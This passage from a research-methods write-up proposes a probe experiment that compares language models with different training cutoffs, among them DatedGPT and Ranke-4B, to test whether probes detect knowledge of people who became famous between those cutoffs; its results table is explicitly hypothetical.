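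*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of models trained on old Polish text, lists other model families. TiMaGPT has twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so anyone who became famous between the wars is a candidate. The same precautions apply here. For example, Charles A. Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, but his father, a congressman of the same name, was already in the newspapers before 1913.

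Two other kinds of model are unsuitable for this comparison. *Lüshi-1840* notes that a modern model fine-tuned on old text has no real cutoff, because it was already trained on modern text. Checkpoints saved during ordinary training are unsuitable too, because developers usually shuffle the training text, so an early checkpoint has been trained on some text from every period.

### The missing probe experiment

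Nobody seems to have run the two-model probe experiment, but the base versions of DatedGPT for 2015 and 2021 would be a reasonable pair for it. It is unclear whether each model's cutoff falls at the start or the end of its year, so a cautious researcher would treat the earlier cutoff as December 2015 and the later one as January 2021. With a one-year margin on each side, people who became famous from 2017 to 2019 qualify. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, was little known until she won a Democratic primary in June 2018. Her case also shows why early mentions need checking even with old models. Astronomers had named an asteroid after her for a school science prize in 2007, and educational web pages include that sort of fact.

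The experiment needs four groups, matched as closely as possible:

- people famous since before 2013, including some with only moderate coverage;
- newcomers, who became famous from 2017 to 2019;
- people who became famous from 2023 onwards, after both cutoffs;
- people who are still obscure.

The researcher trains a probe for each model on the same half of the long-famous and obscure names, then scores everyone else. The newcomers must not appear in either training set. Because the two probes have different scales, the researcher should compute AUROCs against the obscure group and convert them into distances in standard deviations, as in the comparison of four groups within one model. The figures below are hypothetical.

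| Distance above the obscure group | 2015 model | 2021 model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-famous | 2.4 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| Newcomers | 0.3 | 2.2 | +1.9 |
| Famous after both cutoffs | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

The effect is 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 standard deviations. Newcomers scored above obscure people 58% of the time in the earlier model (AUROC 0.58) and 94% of the time in the later one (AUROC 0.94). The newcomers' initial 0.3 has the same possible causes as in the four-group comparison.

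People who became famous after both cutoffs provide a check on the probes. The 2021 probe might give more weight than the 2015 probe to some feature of recent celebrities' names, which would raise the newcomers' scores even if the 2021 model had no new information about them. It would also raise the scores of people who became famous after both cutoffs. In the example, those scores barely change, so the difference in weighting explains little of the newcomers' gain.

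If the newcomers' distance did not change either, the researcher should count their mentions in the later model's training text and ask the model about them. The model may not have learned who they are, as with most of the authors on the DeepSeek list. If it can state hard facts about them and the probe still ranks them with the unknown names, the probe responds to something other than knowledge.

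Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling people, keeping each person's scores from both models together. This doesn't account for chance differences between two training runs, but using all twelve DatedGPT models can. For each newcomer, the researcher plots the score against the time from the start of fame to the model's cutoff. The score should be flat for cutoffs before the start of fame and rise for later ones. A rise that begins two years too early would point to leakage or a wrong date of fame. The length of the rise would show how long before the cutoff a person must become famous for a model of this size to learn the name.

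Even in a well-matched family, the later model was trained on six more years of text about everything. A stricter version would continue training two copies of one base model on the same recent text, but remove all documents about a random half of the newcomers for one copy and about the other half for the other copy. Each newcomer would then be covered in the added training text of only one copy, and both copies would have the same tokenizer, size and cutoff. Kandpal and colleagues similarly deleted documents to test answers to trivia questions. The extra training would cost much less than building a model from scratch, but removing every document about a famous person is difficult because many mention the person only in passing.
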